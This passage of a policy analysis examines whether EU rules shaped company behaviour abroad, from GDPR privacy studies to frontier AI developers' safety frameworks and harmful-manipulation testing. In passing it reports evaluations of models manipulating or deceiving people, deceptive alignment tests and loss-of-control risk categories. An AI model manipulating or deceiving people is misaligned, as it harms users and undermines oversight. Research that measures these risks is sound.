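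Peukert and colleagues favour the second interpretation and tested several alternatives. Piracy websites, which had little reason to obey the GDPR, showed no significant change. Websites in general also showed no significant change when the EU adopted the law in April 2016, two years before it applied. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data broke in March 2018. The researchers still avoid strong causal claims because they had no clear counterfactual.

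Some of the sites in the last row may also have had a legal duty. The researchers could not use English as a sign of an EU audience, and they had country-level traffic data for fewer than half of the sites. An American shop with customers in Britain, which was still in the EU in 2018, could therefore have been put in the wrong group. Other ways of sorting the sites gave similar or larger falls, so the result probably does not depend on one definition, but some sites could still have been misclassified.

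### Privacy terms for American users

In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) examined whether American companies extended the GDPR's protections to American users. He collected weekly versions of websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 websites aimed at US users, none run from the EU, and 336 aimed at EU users.

The American policies changed when the GDPR took effect. Their average length grew by 16.7% between April and July 2018, from 3,405 to 3,973 words, but the EU policies grew by 59.6%.

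Those two groups contain different kinds of companies, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 pairs of policies in which the same company ran a US and an EU version of its website. The share of newly added text was on average 13.7 percentage points higher in the EU version. Amazon, for example, rewrote its European policies in May 2018 but did not change its American one.

Even identical policies can give people different rights. Pinterest showed American users a policy that listed the GDPR's rights but offered them only to users in the European Economic Area. To catch such cases, Frankenreiter used hand-coded scores of how many of nine GDPR requirements each policy met, covering 150 policies from the US group and 96 from the EU group. The EU websites' average score rose from 1.57 in April 2018 to 6.13 in October. In October the US websites averaged 2.98 for EU users but only 1.23 for American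 users. Of the 150 US websites, 58 favoured EU users, and only 10 gave American users more than half of the nine protections.

The scores also show that many US websites rewrote large parts of their policies without improving the position of American users. A company's conduct could also differ from its policy. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on, but turned it on automatically for many American users.

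Frankenreiter then tested Bradford's explanation that companies apply one standard everywhere because separating markets is expensive. If that explanation is right, a single standard should be most common among companies with many EU users and among small companies, which gain less from building a second system. He looked at the 70 US websites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. A website's share of EU visitors was not significantly related to whether it treated all users equally, and larger websites were more likely to do so than smaller ones.

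He suggests that large companies may have wanted to reassure customers, or to persuade American regulators that new laws were unnecessary. In the second case, companies would have applied the EU's standard at home because of American politics. The change might not have happened if either the standard or the political reason had been missing, so it would be a mistake to credit it entirely to the EU.

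### What a large archive adds

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, assembled 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning more than two decades. They mainly compared the same websites at six-month intervals. They had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected.

The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and much of that growth came before the GDPR. A researcher who compared only those two dates might have credited all of it to the law. With the full series, Amos and colleagues could see an exceptional spike in updates in the first half of 2018, among both popular and obscure websites.

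To check the cause, they then chose 20 GDPR-related phrases that had each appeared in fewer than 1% of policies in early 2015. In the first half of 2018, policies containing at least one of these phrases had grown by an average of 136 lines since the previous version, compared with 15 lines for the rest. This is good evidence that the GDPR prompted much of the rewriting. It cannot show who benefited, because the archive does not record where its crawlers were when they saved a page, and some websites show different policies in different countries.

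Only 25.8% of the archive's policies from 2019 mentioned web beacons, tiny hidden images used for tracking, although an earlier study had found them on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites. Some of the gap may be because websites link to their advertisers' policies instead of describing the technology themselves, but it is too large for policies to be a reliable measure of tracking.

### Why the findings conflict

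Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler were more positive about the GDPR's reach than Frankenreiter was. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared companies' US and EU privacy policies and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. According to an interview with them in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, the sample was 177 firms, and a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether the GDPR affected a firm's American policy.

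The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. A company can give all users the same policy and still reserve rights in it for Europeans, as Pinterest did. Equal treatment is also not always evidence of EU influence. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 US websites did not favour EU users, but a sizeable share of the US websites had not tried to comply with the GDPR for anyone.

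The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found their results consistent with the explanation that running different standards within one firm is costly, which Frankenreiter doubts. But he measured a company's exposure to the EU by its share of European visitors, while they found that European offices mattered. Both results could be right if the pressure comes from inside the company. In the interview, Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European colleagues may persuade a firm's American staff to take the GDPR seriously.

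The study of trackers and the study of privacy terms are easier to reconcile. Removing a tracker usually means changing how the website is built, whereas a company can limit a right to Europeans by adding one sentence. Frankenreiter accepts that his method would miss changes like the fall in trackers. He also mainly studied the most visited websites, while Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites accounted for most of the fall in tracking. Still, the technical explanation has limits. Research by Adrian Dabrowski and co-authors, which Frankenreiter cites, showed that many websites used cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU.

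The evidence indicates that the GDPR had a modest effect abroad. It led many American companies to rewrite their policies and probably caused a small, brief fall in tracking beyond its legal reach. But most of the popular American websites that strengthened their terms reserved at least some of the new rights for Europeans.

### California's own privacy law

California enacted its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) a month after the GDPR took effect, as the legal blog post *GDPR and CCPA* (2021) notes. The CCPA took effect on 1 January 2020 and gives consumers similar rights to see, move and delete their personal data. From then on, an American company that gave its users the right to delete their data could have been responding to either law.

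The CCPA's timing does little to weaken the studies above. Peukert and colleagues estimated the change in trackers at the end of May 2018, before California passed the law, and both their data and Frankenreiter's end before it took effect. Anticipation of the CCPA could explain some changes in 2019, but not the spike in May 2018.

Later research is harder to interpret because the places compared with Europe may have privacy laws of their own. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on a study of online tracking whose "US" location was California, where the CCPA applies. Comparing it with Europe therefore cannot show what companies do without a privacy law.

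If the GDPR inspired the CCPA, as Crum reports, some of the CCPA's effects are indirect effects of the GDPR. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) examines what was driving the wave of American privacy bills. It concludes, in a passage that Frankenreiter quotes, that the GDPR's influence in the US had mostly been on companies' behaviour rather than on legislation.

Researchers had 19 months between the GDPR taking effect and the CCPA doing so. The gap between the AI Act's model duties and SB 53 was five months.

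### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Peukert and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft of the AI Act had heavy fines and applied outside the EU, both of which could help produce a Brussels effect. Neither feature makes such an effect easier to measure, and almost none of the conditions that made the GDPR studies possible exist for frontier AI.

| What the GDPR studies had | Frontier AI |
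|---|---|
| Thousands of companies | Around a dozen developers |
| Many websites outside the law's scope | The AI Act covers every large developer on the EU market |
| Behaviour that anyone could record from outside | Most testing happens inside companies, and the detailed reports go to the AI Office |
| One dominant rule, with duties and fines starting on the same day | EU duties from August 2025 and EU fines from August 2026, with SB 53 taking effect in between |
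| Users and terms that researchers could compare by location | Usually the same model and the same safety framework for everyone |

The lack of companies alone would defeat the method that Peukert and colleagues used. Their estimate for websites outside the GDPR had a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, of 0.0011 and rested on 68,567 sites. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases. With 12 companies that varied as much as the websites did, the standard error would be about:

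0.0011 × √(68,567 / 12) ≈ 0.083

The 90% confidence interval around the same 2.2% fall would then run from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 12%. Even the 7.6% fall among EU websites with EU audiences would be indistinguishable from no change. This kind of study could detect an EU rule's effect on frontier developers only if the effect were very large.

Frankenreiter could compare Amazon's American and European policies because Amazon could easily write two. Training a second frontier model is expensive, which makes a Brussels effect more likely but also harder to measure, because there is no separate American version to show what the company would do without the EU rule.

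Outsiders can still observe some conduct, for example by asking a model the same questions from Paris and from Chicago and comparing the answers, much as researchers compared websites. But this would reveal little about testing before release, which is central to the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

Two of the methods used to study the GDPR work without thousands of companies or an exempt group. Researchers can search developers' documents for wording that was rare before an EU rule introduced it, as Amos and colleagues did. They can also check whom each commitment covers, as Frankenreiter did. If a developer expressly limits a commitment to the EU, that is strong evidence both that EU law caused the commitment and that it has not spread. A worldwide commitment is harder to interpret, because the developer might have made it even without EU law.

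## The first safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to early 2025

Twelve AI developers had published a safety framework by 17 February 2025, more than five months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which assembled an archive of every public version, still counted twelve in September 2026. The number of developers with a published framework therefore did not grow in the first year of EU duties. If EU rules changed these frameworks, the change must be in their text, or in versions that only the AI Office has.

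### The frameworks that came before Seoul

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces these policies to a 2023 proposal by METR itself, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments.

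OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one such framework. The company scored each model's risk both before and after adding safeguards, in several categories including cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

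The Code cannot have caused these three frameworks, because no draft of it existed yet. The AI Act was not yet in force either. The Seoul commitments came too late to explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because it published its framework four days before making the commitments and probably knew their terms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the commitments drew on all three companies' frameworks.

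### Fifteen days in February 2025

| Date | Developer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework (beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company | First framework |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic, an American start-up building coding models | First framework |
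| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Revision |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | First framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Revision |
| 6 February 2025 | G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | First framework |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | First framework |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | First framework |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | First framework (draft) |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere, a Canadian developer | First framework |
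| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA, the chip maker | First framework |

Developers published six of these documents in the sixteen months up to 2 February 2025 and eight in the next fifteen days. At the earlier rate, they would have published about 0.2 in fifteen days. Annual totals don't show this burst. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Eight companies had already acted by 17 February, but the annual count alone might suggest an EU effect because the AI Act's duties began that year.

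The Seoul deadline is the best explanation for the timing. The companies had promised to publish by the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Five of the eight documents appeared in the week before the summit, two during it, and NVIDIA's six days after it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Meta's new framework, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted that the deadline would lead to several more within a week, and five followed. Because this prediction was made in advance, it is better evidence of the deadline's effect than an explanation fitted to the dates afterwards.

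Several companies also gave the Seoul commitments as their reason. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says it "has its genesis in" them. Amazon presented its framework as consistent with its endorsement of the commitments, and Meta (2025) presented its own as "in line with" the commitment it had made in Seoul. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) described G42's document as a culmination of its pledge. These statements would be weak evidence on their own, because companies like to be seen keeping their promises, but the dates support them.

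The deadline explains Google DeepMind's revision less well. The UK government had asked for a framework only from companies that did not have one, and Google already had one. The company may have wanted something new to show in Paris. OpenAI, which also had a framework, published only a progress report on 7 February and said it would revise its framework later in the year. Anthropic did not publish a new version until 31 March.

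Imitation explains the frameworks' content better than it explains their dates. The Seoul commitments let companies define risk thresholds using a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Even so, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's framework is especially close to OpenAI's 2023 policy. Both score models before and after safeguards and allow deployment only if the final score is medium or lower, a procedure that the Seoul text does not mention. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so the similarity may have come from cooperation between partners.

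Companies can also write similar frameworks because they took advice from the same organizations. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework, and G42 said that METR and SaferAI, another nonprofit, had helped it develop its own. Neither imitation nor shared advice explains why so many companies published in the same fortnight, since they could have copied Anthropic at any time after September 2023.

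Developers could also have been preparing for the Code. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), published in January, quotes the Code's second draft, which committed signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the AI Office. The requirement was public before the February frameworks, so anticipation passes the hoop test. But a company preparing only for the Code had no reason to publish anything in early February, because the draft called for companies to give the framework to a regulator and the legal duties were still six months away.

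The compute threshold in Microsoft's framework also suggests that its drafters had US rules in mind rather than the EU's. Microsoft promised to screen every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations for signs of dangerous capabilities. That figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and is ten times the AI Act's threshold. A company writing mainly for the AI Act would more likely have chosen 10^25. The number may have mattered little in practice, because Microsoft also promised to screen any smaller model that it expected to have frontier capabilities.

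Without the Code, nearly all of the February frameworks would probably have appeared when they did. The Code's drafts may still have influenced individual clauses or made some companies more willing to write a document they would soon need anyway.

### Companies that promised and did not publish

Four of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had a safety framework by that summer: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere published theirs around the Paris summit. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) did not publish a framework for severe risks. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not include either among the published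 policies.

The British government added further companies to its official list on 7 February 2025. Of the four that joined after May 2024, Magic and NVIDIA have published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax have not. That leaves eight of the twenty companies without one, including all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gave the same figure in November 2025. Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, so none of the eight appears to have published one since.

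The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, but they led half of the original companies that still owed a framework to publish one. They seem to have worked mainly while the summit was drawing attention to them.

IBM and Mistral AI later signed the Code in full, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the Code has led either company to publish a framework. This is only weak evidence that the Code had no effect on them, because either company may have no model with systemic risk or may have sent a framework only to the AI Office.

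Companies that did publish often kept only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. METR found that Cohere's framework had no conditions for halting development or deployment, although these were part of the Seoul promise.

### How much of the Code already existed

When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, its drafters had two years of company frameworks to draw on. METR's December 2025 comparison roughly measures how many of the Code's topics companies already covered. Ten of the twelve policies it examined predate the Code's publication. The last column leaves out Google DeepMind and xAI because they had revised their policies after that date.

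| Element | All 12 policies | The 10 that predate the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | 10 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | 10 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 10 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 7 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 7 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 7 |
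| Evaluations designed to find a model's full capabilities | 7 | 6 |

Each of these elements appeared in most of the older policies. Their presence in a framework is therefore poor evidence of EU influence, even if the developer added them after August 2025.

Lily Stelling and co-authors made a more direct comparison in 2025. For each of the Code's safety and security measures, they collected any matching passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. In the version of their study based on the Code's third draft, they found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They did not treat a match as proof of compliance. A vague sentence about outside testing can count as a precedent for a detailed duty to arrange it, so the mapping is better evidence of which subjects were familiar than of how much companies were already doing.

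A later study shows how large that difference can be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

The weakest areas were:

- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
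- **Unknown risks.** Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside their predefined categories.
- **Loss of control.** Companies mostly described research they hoped to do in place of safeguards they would apply.
- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

These criteria overlap with the Code's requirements on risk tiers, acceptable risk and loss of control, though they are not the Code's own. Few companies had made precise commitments on these points, so any later effect of the EU rules should be easiest to see there. Only the Code requires forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier, so these forecasts are another good place to look.

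Even a large improvement would not have to come from the law, because a company that adopted the best practice already in use at any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Practices that no company had before the Code are better evidence of its influence than practices that spread from one company to another.

Developers can also pick up EU requirements from the advisers who helped them with their first frameworks. METR (2025) has published a model framework that draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and an older version used the Code's third draft. A company that copied this template would adopt the Code's terms even if it had never signed the Code.

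### Whether codifying a practice keeps it in place

Even where the Code copied existing practice, it could stop companies from dropping that practice later. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. According to Zhu, the April 2025 version replaced this with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. The Code, published three months later, required outside evaluators, with exceptions.

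There is much less evidence that the Code has prevented such losses since. Google signed the Code, which asks for measurable risk tiers. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had described a substantial acceleration in AI progress, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In its revision of 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Act's duties began, the company removed the number and the dates, and now compares progress only with "historical rates". The copy that Google sends to the AI Office may be more precise, but the public commitment became harder to measure.

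Zhu also compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment, using a language model for much of the initial coding. He found that developers had weakened, removed or moved to another document 78% of the existing commitments that changed materially in revisions published before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and 72% in later revisions.

That small fall is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. Among the three developers with revisions in both periods, Zhu's counts show that the share rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI, but fell from 71% to 38% at Google DeepMind. All three had signed at least the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Companies might have weakened their frameworks even more without the new laws, but these figures show no general halt to weakening.

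A legal minimum can also give a company a reason to do less than it had promised. In February 2025 Microsoft committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. A year later it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its change log that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". This is unusually direct evidence that a rule changed a framework, although the change weakened the commitment. Both the Code and SB 53 call for a yearly review, so Microsoft's explanation does not show which it was following.

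## Harmful manipulation: a risk named in the EU Code and absent from California's law

Harmful manipulation is probably the clearest available test of whether the Code changed developers' safety frameworks. The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess it, and California's SB 53 leaves it out. A few months before the Code was final, two leading developers had also considered the risk and decided not to cover it.

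The Future of Life Institute, which compared company policies with the Code in late 2025, lists the four risks that signatories must always identify: "CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offense, and harmful manipulation". The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

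SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines by a threshold of "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage above $1 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the qualifying events (help with CBRN weapons, autonomous crimes or cyberattacks, and escape from control), and manipulation is not among them. Swindling people out of more than $1 billion might qualify as autonomous theft if a model did it on its own, but a campaign that used a model to swing an election would not qualify.

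The Seoul commitments name no specific risks, and the New York and Illinois laws mostly follow SB 53. A developer that cared only about those rules had no reason to add manipulation to its framework.

However, OpenAI's first framework already tracked persuasion in December 2023, so including the category is weak evidence of EU influence. Better evidence comes from what a developer had decided earlier and which of its documents it changed.

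### The category by date

| Date | Document | Treatment of the risk | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Persuasion removed | Did not meet the criteria for severe harm |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Considered and left out | Not yet well enough understood |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code | One of four named risks | |
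| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | One "exploratory" capability level | Builds on the company's own research |
| 2 March 2026 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, version 1.1 | "Nascent" risk tiers | None specific to manipulation |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, without tiers | To meet legal requirements, including the Code |

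OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company judged that persuasion fell outside that scope. OpenAI planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Public drafts of the Code had included manipulation since November 2024, so the prospect of an EU duty did not stop OpenAI from dropping persuasion from its framework.

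The category returned thirteen months later in a separate document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (Microsoft's has the same title). OpenAI presents it as a way to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws and as its public summary for the Code. The wording supports the view that OpenAI wrote it for those purposes. OpenAI uses the Code's phrase for manipulation, "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Its entry on loss of control, which both the Code and SB 53 cover, includes SB 53's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

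Anthropic took a similar path. In its May 2025 policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but concluded, after consulting experts, that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, it was describing the framework in almost the same sentence, with "harmful manipulation" added at the end.

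Anthropic added the new tiers on 2 March 2026, according to the framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces. The entry also lists revisions to tiers "across all four systemic risk categories" to fit Anthropic's evolving threat models. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, whereas California's is "catastrophic risk". Since the entry refers to four categories, the December version may already have listed manipulation without tiers. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions.

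If the Code prompted these changes, both companies were slow to respond. They had signed it by August 2025, but Anthropic's tiers appeared seven months after the AI Act's duties began, and OpenAI's category almost ten months after. The companies may have waited until enforcement, due in August 2026, was closer. They may also have covered manipulation earlier in the copies they sent to the AI Office.

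### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain a voluntary safety policy alongside the document they wrote for regulators. If they had come to see manipulation as a severe risk for their own reasons, it should have appeared in the voluntary policies too, but it has not.

Anthropic's case is especially informative because it published a new version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and added the manipulation tiers to its compliance framework just six days later. As Anthropic described them in July, the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic had the same models, competitors and knowledge of the risk when it wrote both documents. The main relevant difference is that the compliance framework has to satisfy regulators, and California's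 law does not require it to cover manipulation.

Anthropic also left manipulation out when it proposed rules for the whole industry in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four catastrophic risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and automated AI research. If Anthropic had become convinced that manipulation was among the worst risks, it would probably have included it.

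OpenAI's voluntary policy is still the Preparedness Framework. Zhu's archive, which runs to September 2026, contains no version later than April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion. OpenAI says it keeps this policy partly for situations where its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. But the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI's policy does not track.

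Very likely, neither company would have listed harmful manipulation in these documents without the Code. But SB 53 may be the reason the public can see the category, because it gave the companies a stronger reason than the Code did to publish the documents. Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before the Californian law took effect, and said the framework's purpose was to comply with SB 53.

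### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind's case is harder because the company has only one framework, so there is no separate voluntary policy to compare it with. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a blog post by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that the company has not published a separate compliance document.

The company's explanation does not mention the EU. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new category "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. This is credible, since DeepMind researchers had published work on the subject in 2024, and a company without that expertise would have found it harder to define a capability level. But Google had not included manipulation in its February 2025 revision despite this research, so the research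 does not explain why the category appeared that September.

Google was probably not imitating its main rivals. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among its influences, along with documents from METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum, but at that point OpenAI had just dropped persuasion and Anthropic had declined to add it.

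Public concern is a more plausible alternative explanation. Fear of AI interference in elections was high during 2024, but Google left manipulation out of its framework that year, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its own five months after the US presidential election. Worry about chatbots' influence on their users was growing in September 2025, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from Google's parent company and others eleven days before Google revised its framework. That is very little time to design a new risk category. The inquiry also concerned chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, whereas Google's category covers people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm.

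The rest of Google's revision gives the best evidence that the Code mattered. The company added a more detailed risk assessment process whose steps have the same names as the Code's: identification, analysis and acceptance determination. It promised to update the framework at least yearly, or sooner if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence had been "materially undermined". The Code sets the same test in nearly the same words. Google usually refers to "severe" risk, but in this passage it uses the term "systemic risk".

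Somebody at Google therefore almost certainly consulted the Code while working on the revision, although the company did not list it among its influences. The same revision added one of the Code's four named risks, using the Code's name for it, so the Code was probably why Google added it then. Given its research, Google might have added something similar later anyway.

### How the others may have copied Google

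Imitation of Google explains the wording Anthropic and OpenAI used about manipulation better than it explains their decision to address it. Google described its level as "exploratory and subject to further research" and said it "may be substantially changed over time". Eight months later, OpenAI called its own approach "exploratory" and repeated the other two phrases almost word for word. Anthropic calls its tiers "nascent", which is also how Google describes the research.

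OpenAI either copied Google's caveat or took it from the same source. In either case, the other companies may have learned from Google's example how little they could promise and still cover the risk. But they did not add manipulation to their voluntary policies, where imitation of a competitor would most likely have shown up.

Anthropic or OpenAI could also have taken the category from METR's template framework, which is based on the Code and lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks.

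### Developers without the category

Signing the Code did not lead every developer to add manipulation to its public framework. Amazon signed the Code in full, but its February 2025 framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Zhu's archive contains no later version as of September 2026. Amazon may have covered manipulation in a document for the AI Office, or it may have done nothing about it.

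Microsoft, another full signatory, tracked CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy in its February 2025 framework. That shows only that Microsoft did not have a category for harmful manipulation before the Code.

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, was focusing on cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison in late 2025. xAI published its framework in August 2025, after it had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and after the AI Act's duties had begun. The framework covered malicious use, loss of control, and whether a model tended to deceive its users. Deceiving users is related to manipulation, but it is much narrower than a category for influencing large populations.

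These companies do not allow a clean comparison between signatories and non-signatories. The Future of Life Institute's table covers eight companies, five of which had published a framework. Only Google's framework had a category for manipulation, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also signed at least the relevant chapter. The later changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are more informative than the differences between companies.

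### Whether testing changed

CSET explains that the Code requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk they identify, using methods such as benchmarks, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies with human participants. They must also estimate each risk's probability and severity.

Google's testing did change. In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on one of its model families, described frontier safety tests for CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, but not for manipulation. Later that year, after adding manipulation to its framework, Google published the results of manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

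*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) expands those tests into several experiments on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how they worked:

1. The researchers recruited people and measured their initial attitudes.
2. They randomly assigned each participant to a model with explicit steering, a model with non-explicit steering, or a baseline without AI.
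3. They measured the participants' attitudes again, observed what they did, gave them a survey and debriefed them.

The experiments measured efficacy, or how far the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, including in decisions with real stakes. They also measured propensity, or how readily the model uses manipulative techniques. The distinction matters because a model can try to manipulate people often without succeeding, or can be dangerous when someone instructs it well even if it rarely manipulates anyone unprompted.

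If a model reaches Google's new capability level, the company can offer it to outside users only after an internal review of a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google attached no such requirement to its exploratory levels for misalignment. But in April 2026, it added lower levels to detect some risks earlier, and these covered CBRN threats and a model's stealth and situational awareness, not manipulation.

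The Code probably contributed to Google's testing, because the tests followed from a category that the Code probably prompted. This attribution is weaker than the one for the category itself, because Google already had researchers working on manipulation who might have run similar experiments anyway, and the Code did not require the company to publish its tests in such detail. None of the three countries is in the EU, which is slightly surprising if the main purpose was to satisfy the AI Office, though English speakers may have been easier to recruit.

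Even a real increase in testing may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) evaluated frontier models in several environments and found that their manipulation rankings changed from task to task. The highest rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is unusual in deployed products. A developer could therefore satisfy a duty to test for manipulation with one scenario in which its model happened to do well. Google tests in three subject areas, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

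OpenAI, by contrast, stopped reporting persuasion tests as part of its main safety assessments three months before the Code appeared. Its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 reported tests in which the model tried to get another model to give it money or say a secret word. No law required these tests. In April, the day after OpenAI published its new framework, it released a system card for o3 and o4-mini whose frontier risk assessments covered only the three remaining tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

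OpenAI did not reverse that decision in its May 2026 framework. It estimates the probability and severity of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but wrote that it was "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. The framework has three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. In the manipulation section, OpenAI warns that "this risk tier" may change, although the section contains no tier. The fuller version for the AI Office may define one.

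OpenAI argued that for many manipulation risks, including influence operations, "system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring" work better than evaluating models before release. The argument has some merit, because the damage from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whether anyone believes them, and a laboratory test can measure little of that. But Google's experiments show that a company can at least test whether a model changes individual people's minds. OpenAI also gave a very similar argument in April 2025 for removing the persuasion category, when it preferred to rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse, so its approach to the risk had hardly changed even though the category had returned.

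The AI Office appears to see monitoring as an addition to testing. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it presented ways to analyse how people use models after release. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), this information can "complement pre-deployment evaluations". If the Office keeps this view, OpenAI would have to develop manipulation tests or justify their absence. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand its reasons.

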